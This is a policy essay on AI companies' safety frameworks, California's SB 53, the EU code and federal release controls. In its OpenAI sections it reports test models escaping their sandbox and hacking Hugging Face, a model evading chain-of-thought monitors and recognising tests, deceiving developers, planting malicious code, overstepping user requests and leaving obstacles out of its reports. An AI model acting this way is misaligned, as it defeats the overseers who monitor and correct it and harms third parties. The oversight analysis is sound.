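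Anthropic's actions since February fit that mixed verdict. It held back Mythos and postponed its next model, which it would have had little reason to do if it had rewritten its policy simply to avoid ever slowing down. But it has slowed down only when and for as long as it chose, as the rewritten policy allows.

### A voluntary delay compared with a binding rule

Anthropic chose to wait until January, which gives outsiders some evidence that its leaders will give up part of a lead for the sake of safety. A delay required by law would have shown only that the company obeys the law. Leaders who can use their judgement can also respond to dangers that no rule covers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

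People can rely on a binding rule without knowing what a company's leaders are like, and the rule keeps working after those leaders leave or change their minds. The US government did not need Amodei's agreement when it forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. The November delay, by contrast, ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, and a company in a close race may become easier to satisfy as its lead shrinks.

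Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones, but he recommends that the law require every developer to wait at least 60 days. Acting alone, the company will wait less than a quarter as long as it thinks everyone should, which gives a rough estimate of how much competition weakens voluntary restraint. A wait that also binds competitors would put Anthropic at much less of a disadvantage, so the gap doesn't make Amodei a hypocrite.

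His wider proposal is close to the promise Anthropic made in 2023. He wants the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. Anthropic would then be under roughly the rule it gave up in February, but the rule would also apply to its American competitors, and Anthropic's directors couldn't rewrite it.

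## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra models

OpenAI's safety framework contains a rule much like the one Anthropic gave up in February 2026. If a model reaches the highest danger level, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified strong enough protections. In August 2026 a model called Astra approached that level. OpenAI slowed its training and released it on 3 September. The company cancelled the release of Astra's successor less than four weeks later, then released another version in November.

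### From test results to a decision

OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach when it published a separate framework for its legal duties. The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three AI abilities that could cause such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

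Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI starts with automated tests when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Staff are supposed to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. The results go into a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group, which either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack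 by human experts. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its decision.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a safeguards report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. For a model that is good at hacking, the dangers include a criminal writing prompts that get past its refusals and the model attacking a system nobody asked it to attack.

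The group then sends its advice to management, which decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, the group should try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework requires and which it only allows or encourages. Its title is a fair reading of the text, since the chief executive can accept any risk the group has identified. The procedure can still affect decisions, because an executive who wants to release a dangerous model has to do so after colleagues have described the danger in writing, and other employees can ask what they wrote.

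### The directors' power to stop a release

The framework lets the board's Safety and Security Committee see how decisions are made and demand reports, and it lets the full board reverse a decision. The committee gained a stronger power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change.

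Under the terms it agreed with them, the committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and can attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

On paper, this gives the committee the right to decide, which Anthropic's trust does not have over an ordinary launch. Nobody outside knows whether the committee has ever used that right. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

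The directors who removed Altman in 2023 also had clear legal power to act, but they had to reinstate him within days because the staff would not accept the firing. Employees would have less reason to revolt over a delay to one model than over the removal of a chief executive. The committee's greater weakness is probably its dependence on management's briefings.

### The April 2025 revision

OpenAI adopted the framework's second version on 15 April 2025. The first version had covered persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs on a scale that could, for example, help swing an election. OpenAI now tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It would instead ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and look for violations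 after release.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed AI safety researcher thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and its dangers are less clear-cut than those of a chemical weapon.

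The researcher has a point about testing, but a team that looks for propaganda after release can find a campaign only once it has started. OpenAI released the sycophantic ChatGPT update ten days after the revision. The old persuasion tests might well have missed the problem too, because the update flattered users rather than arguing with them, but the revision left the framework with no category close to it.

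The new version also introduced the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements, for Critical as well as High systems, if a rival releases a system carelessly. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent such a race, but it is easy to keep if the rival's safeguards are weak. Suppose OpenAI normally required a model to refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival released one that refused 60 per cent. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 65 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. It would also judge for itself whether the change meaningfully increased the overall risk. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra.

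### GPT-4.1 and the missing safety report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week as the revision. It said the model was not a frontier model, meaning one that advances what AI can do. When a CyberScoop reporter asked about this for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, the company pointed to the new framework, which applies only to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing safeguards report covers.

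SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built a financial advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated tests. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic or allow deliberate misuse. The researchers got better results after spending four to five hours rewriting their instructions from scratch, but they expected many businesses to reuse their old ones.

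These findings don't show that OpenAI broke its framework. A financial chatbot that ignores its instructions can damage a business, but it won't kill thousands of people, and nobody showed that GPT-4.1 came near a High threshold. The findings do show why the framework's scope matters. OpenAI's earlier safety reports had covered both ordinary and catastrophic failures, so when it classed GPT-4.1 as outside the frontier, customers lost information about both.

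OpenAI had previously committed to testing fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training for particular purposes, but it dropped that commitment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought reasonable people could disagree about whether the testing was necessary, and that dropping the commitment was better than breaking it. He was more troubled that OpenAI had not been clearer about dropping it. OpenAI also did not make clear whether the Safety Advisory Group, which settles doubtful cases, had ruled on GPT-4.1. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether reviewers had found the model harmless or had never examined it.

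### The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, as the framework recommends, and they got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model, and an unreleased one that the company has since deactivated.

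The incident exposed a gap in the review process. A capabilities report depends on test results, so the most dangerous version of a model has to run before the Safety Advisory Group has a report to review. OpenAI had monitored its most advanced training runs and its internal use of models, but not every test in which a model could use tools.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Began pausing research work after the Hugging Face incident |
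| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| 18 August | Described a two-week training pause and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

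OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It then resumed the work one project at a time. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also delayed some of Astra's training.

Astra had played no part in the break-in, but early in August it did so well in hacking tests that staff could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this on 7 August, along with a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

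The new monitoring uses small detectors that continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimated that this would add roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for monitored work. If such work took up half of a company's computing power, its total needs would rise by about 10 per cent. That is a large expense for a developer of OpenAI's size, and good evidence that the company took the problem seriously.

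OpenAI's rivals had not committed to waiting. Days before the 18 August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Whether the pauses followed the rule

The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical cyber ability until it had specified the standards that its safeguards and security had to meet. OpenAI had not worked out these standards when it adopted the revision in 2025, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

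OpenAI's halt in August was partial. It held back its largest run and paused work that did not meet the new security requirements, but continued smaller-scale training and testing of Astra. OpenAI can argue that the rule did not yet apply, because it did not designate the model as Critical until 1 September, and by then it had described the protections it thought sufficient. It also needed to run the model to test those protections.

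The argument is reasonable, but it means that the date of the designation decided how strict the rule was. OpenAI chose that date, which was four days after the large run had restarted. The company also does not appear to have published the promised update before the release. On 18 August it said only that it would revise the framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the revision was in progress. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard for its most dangerous model while preparing to launch it, and published the standard in blog posts. The standard may be good, but the purpose of a framework is to settle such standards in advance, and OpenAI had not done so.

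The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the report was right, OpenAI disbanded the group that measured catastrophic risks about a month before its first Critical designation.

### The evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra

There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with 20 serious software flaws, disclosed so recently that the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. While exploiting these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

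OpenAI cited several safeguards to justify releasing Astra anyway. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the prompts in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement but not enough by itself, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI added filters outside the model for this reason. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

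The company also tested whether Astra would repeat the July incident by giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

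A result of zero does not show that the true rate is zero. If OpenAI had run 300 such tests (an invented number), zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent, or 10,000 attempts in a million equally tempting tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to the model's training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

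OpenAI prominently reported one finding that counted against release. The company monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and this worked less well for Astra than for Sol. When staff instructed Astra to escape detection, it sometimes did, and it was less likely to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI stressed that the problem appeared mainly in tests where it told the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters OpenAI would need stronger ways to monitor such models.

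OpenAI argues that good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring only the second. But developers rely largely on monitoring to establish that a model behaves well, and Astra could sometimes detect that it was being tested. The decline therefore weakens both protections, though it is hard to say by how much.

Britain's AI Security Institute soon got different results from OpenAI's. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model invented identities to deceive software developers and planted malicious code in shared projects. It often seemed to realise it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Astra may have learned to avoid the particular misconduct seen in July without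 becoming more trustworthy in general.

OpenAI published the full system card on the day of the release, so outsiders could not examine the evidence before the decision. In its announcements of 1 and 3 September, the company said that the safeguards were sufficient, but it did not say what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether the directors' committee had reviewed the release.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 and its replacement

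On 28 September, the day the British institute published its findings, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was too prone to go beyond the user's request without checking first.

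Neither failing is one of the three abilities the framework tracks, but both matter under it. A model with Critical hacking skills needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and poor results on honesty and obedience weaken the case that those safeguards exist. OpenAI may have cancelled the release by applying the framework, or simply because Jain's colleagues thought it unwise. The company has not said which body made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but the framework gave the final decision to Altman or someone he had designated.

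OpenAI had planned the launch for the month after its annual developer conference, which opened the next day, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic because of the delay. But OpenAI lost less by waiting than it would have by withholding GPT-6 Astra, because customers could keep using that model in the meantime. The testers could also cite a measured failure, unlike the staff who had felt that something was off about the sycophantic update in 2025.

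OpenAI was less cautious with GPT-6 Astra, which it was already selling. On 29 September it added an appendix to that model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The new model had to pass a test to show it was good enough to release, but nobody seems to have asked publicly whether the British findings were bad enough to justify limiting GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused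 throughout, so the flaw probably never endangered customers, but the review led OpenAI to repair one layer of protection within three weeks.

The alignment results were less encouraging. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was harder to monitor in some of them. It was the first model OpenAI released that reached the High threshold for speeding up AI research, which is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant engineer.

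OpenAI has not published a full set of results for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't compare the version it cancelled with the one it released. The most natural reading is that GPT-6.1 was clearly worse than the model already on sale and GPT-6.2 was not. If so, OpenAI's standard for release was the previous model. Such a standard can catch a sudden decline but not a slow one. If a model misled users in 2 per cent of reports, and OpenAI let that rate rise by a quarter with each new version, it would pass 6 per cent after five versions. Mowshowitz argues that even equal scores mean the situation has worsened, because models that recognise tests make the scores less trustworthy and people give models more demanding tasks.

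### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson, writing for the newsletter Transformer, gave OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 but called it "incredibly worrying" that the company was making the decision at all. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models during development, and it took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. It also had strong financial reasons to release the model, and a competitor in the same position might have done so.

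A reader replied, correctly, that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it, but the objection is about the decision to release one. AI companies could work under the same arrangement as American universities, whose review boards can block a study but can't require one. OpenAI could still cancel GPT-6.1 for any reason, but it would need someone else's approval to release GPT-6.2.

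Some people suspected that OpenAI had cancelled the model to make its technology sound powerful. Jackson doubted this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The suspicion is hard to dismiss completely while the test results remain private. That secrecy also hurts OpenAI, because if it did cancel the launch for safety reasons, it can't prove this without showing what it found.

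Letting a government decide also has problems. Axios reported that when OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra in August, the Trump administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and companies did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. Officials would also depend on the developer for much of their information, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI may be no more willing than the company to delay a release.

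OpenAI has asked for more outside control and wants public institutions to evaluate models before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would have applied to the run OpenAI restarted on 28 August.

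On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, working partly on its premises. This was the day before it released GPT-6.2 and about five weeks after it dismissed three of its safety researchers. The assessors arrived too late to have much effect on GPT-6.2. For later models, they could provide an account of the test results from outside the company, which was missing in September, and the directors' committee could use it to decide whether to halt a release.

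## Company frameworks as legal duties

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework answered mainly to its staff and the press. Since 1 January 2026, it has also been illegal in California for a large developer to do so. The state leaves almost all of the framework's content to the company, so the legal duty depends heavily on the company's wording.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

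The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The law does not cover fairness, regardless of how many people a biased model harms.

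| What a large developer must do | When |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Continuously, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on a new model, summarising its risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
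| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the framework requires a particular body to review each model, the company now breaks the law by bypassing that body, but it can still legally overrule the body if the framework gives someone else the final decision, as OpenAI's does. The company can also legally rewrite the framework, since it has up to 30 days to explain the change.

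SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law does not include journalists among the recipients, so it would not obviously protect employees who talk to the press, as the GPT-4o testers did when they described their rushed week to the Washington Post.

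Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the framework rules. The penalties go up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In the invented example at the start, a delay cost the company $20 million a week, so a $1 million penalty would equal the cost of about eight hours of delay. An investigation and the publicity around it are probably a stronger deterrent.

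The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with the law by writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about the risks the law covers. The group also points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited some releases and required audits, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

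There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that governments know too little to write good detailed rules, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. A law that makes companies show their evidence can inform stricter laws later. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

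### The break-in that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, carrying out more than 17,000 automated actions in a few hours. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophe has happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

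KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as covered by the exclusion. That seems debatable because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and had not told the models to leave their isolated environment. Even without the exclusion, the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than just exploiting a flaw in its software, and that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

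Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. Pho reported that by September he was saying Newsom had made a mistake in choosing it over the broader SB 1047. By then OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, had asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models break through during development or testing, a rule that would have covered Hugging Face directly (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

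The state investigated the incident despite the reporting threshold. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation, announced in August, and a subpoena served on OpenAI on 29 September.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means.

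Under the code's safety and security chapter, as under SB 53, each company writes its own framework. The chapter goes further by requiring the company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and to proceed only if they are. This requirement is limited because the company also writes the criteria for acceptable risk. Still, the code doesn't let a company release a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable just because it discloses that judgement, whereas SB 53 would if the company's framework did.

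The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed the European Commission to fine developers of these models from 2 August 2026, and gave developers of models on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, which would be much harder to accept as a cost of launching on time than California's $1 million.

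### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken its framework and therefore the law.

The allegation concerned safeguards against the model itself, for example against it deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these for any model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it meant to require them only when that ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. The two readings differ only for a model that hacks well but can't work alone for long, and OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in that group.

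OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It acknowledged that readers could think every High-rated model needed the safeguards when used internally, whatever its autonomy. OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

The intended rule makes some sense, because a model needs more than hacking skill to carry out a long act of sabotage unnoticed. But OpenAI applied caution unevenly. It rated the model's hacking ability High because it couldn't rule that out, though it had no definite evidence. It admitted that it had no robust test of autonomy and relied on substitutes, yet it concluded that the model lacked that ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the safeguards would have applied under either reading of the rule.

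The system card contains some evidence that the model can work autonomously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed it making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes OpenAI's conclusion look less secure, though it doesn't prove that the model could have planned and hidden an attack on its developer. The Midas Project made a similar argument, based on an earlier, weaker model that had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

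OpenAI also wrote that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact, and would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of such use. This made it hard for the company to argue that it had met the stricter requirement anyway, so its defence depended on the requirement not applying.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed.

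The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording. OpenAI could have written both conditions into its rule, but it explained the second only when it released a model that depended on it. SB 53 might still protect OpenAI's claim that it complied, because the law's ban on materially misleading statements about compliance exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. That section has no such exemption for the separate duty to comply with the framework.

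### OpenAI's separate legal framework

On 28 May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as the public summary of the framework required by the European code. The Preparedness Framework still covers practices that OpenAI says go "beyond current legal requirements".

The legal document is broader in some respects. It uses California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. But the legal document calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for that risk.

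The legal document's promises about what happens at each level are less specific. For hacking, its top two levels closely resemble High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't repeat the rule that OpenAI must halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate protections. It promises more generally not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. When Astra approached the Critical level that August, the halt was therefore probably company policy rather than a duty California could enforce directly. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if OpenAI misrepresented what it was doing.

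OpenAI has good reasons to keep two documents. Regulators in California and Europe ask for particular information, and a company may want to try a new safety practice without making every detail a legal duty. But keeping the documents separate also lets OpenAI decide which promises the attorney general can enforce. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, and OpenAI's reported reply did not challenge that. Since May, OpenAI has had a stronger argument that the framework is not legally binding.

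### Why the law may reward weaker promises

Making company frameworks legally binding can reward vague promises. In a hypothetical case, one company promises to monitor all internal use of its most dangerous model in real time, and monitors 95 per cent. Another promises "appropriate" monitoring and monitors 60 per cent. The first company is more careful, but it has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. The first company's lawyers could advise it to monitor the last 5 per cent or to delete the word "all" from its framework, which would cost less.

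A careful company also gains more from a promise that a court can enforce, because customers and governments have more reason to believe it. A company that weakens its framework has to publish a justification, which critics can examine. Precise wording can help reviewers too. If a framework states exactly which models need which safeguard, an executive has less room to argue on launch day that it meant something else.

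According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Legal liability could explain this by discouraging strong promises, but so could competition. Anthropic gave up much of its promise eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and cited competition as one of its reasons.

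A minimum standard would reduce the problem because a company couldn't escape it by rewriting its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised SB 53 in November 2025 and preferred New York's bill, which at that stage required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. "Reasonable" is also vague, but a court rather than the company would decide what it meant.

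### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The federal government has gone further than California and stopped a release that a company had approved. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that the order describes the scheme as voluntary and that section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a permit system without authority from Congress.

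Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, presumably because it could not reliably distinguish foreign users from American ones. Both were available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

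The government cited security concerns, which were plausible because two months earlier Anthropic had considered a model of the same class too good at hacking for general release. But according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, Anthropic said officials had helped test the model and assured the company it was safe. The think tank found that the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. In an article published the day after the withdrawal, the Cato Institute also cited research that casts doubt on whether export rules were meant to cover AI models at all.

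By Anthropic's account, it had cooperated in much the way the voluntary scheme describes but still lost its models. Officials may have learned something new after the tests, or a different group of officials may have disagreed with the testers. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell which, or whether Anthropic changed anything to get the models back.

The next case was OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted. It said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the two cases proved the order had created licensing that was voluntary in name only. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden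 administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

Licensing could be a sensible policy for models this dangerous. The government can act on harms that a company would not have to pay for, and it can hold every American developer to the same standard. Secrecy is harder to defend than licensing itself. An American research ethics board that rejects a study must give the researcher its reasons in writing. A developer needs at least that much to decide whether to strengthen a model's safeguards, limit who can use it or challenge the decision in court.

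The administration finished the details of the scheme in early August but did not publish them. According to a passage quoted by the Center for American Progress, the scheme covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Read literally, that would include a new model that equals existing ones and adds no new danger. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents in September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, the public still did not know which models the scheme covers or who may read its rules, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

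Secrecy also affects companies' internal reviews. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong, includes a complaint that the administration was classifying the details even though most lab staff have no security clearance. A safety reviewer may therefore have to judge whether a model is ready for release without being allowed to read the standard the government will apply.

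## Dismissed reviewers at Google and OpenAI

People who assess risks from inside a company depend on that company for both their jobs and their information. Google parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI research team between December 2020 and February 2021, after a dispute over a paper on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Both companies blamed the researchers' conduct, while the researchers thought the companies had punished them for their work or for speaking up.

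### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper found

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Google team. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. They used existing research, not new experiments, to ask whether developers should keep making language models larger.

Their argument about bias began with who writes the text that models learn from. OpenAI had chosen web pages for GPT-2, an early model, by following links posted on Reddit. A survey had found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were under 30. A model trained on those pages would pick up that group's views, including its prejudices. Filtering could make this worse. One large collection of web text left out every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, and this filter could also remove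 pages where gay people discussed their own lives.

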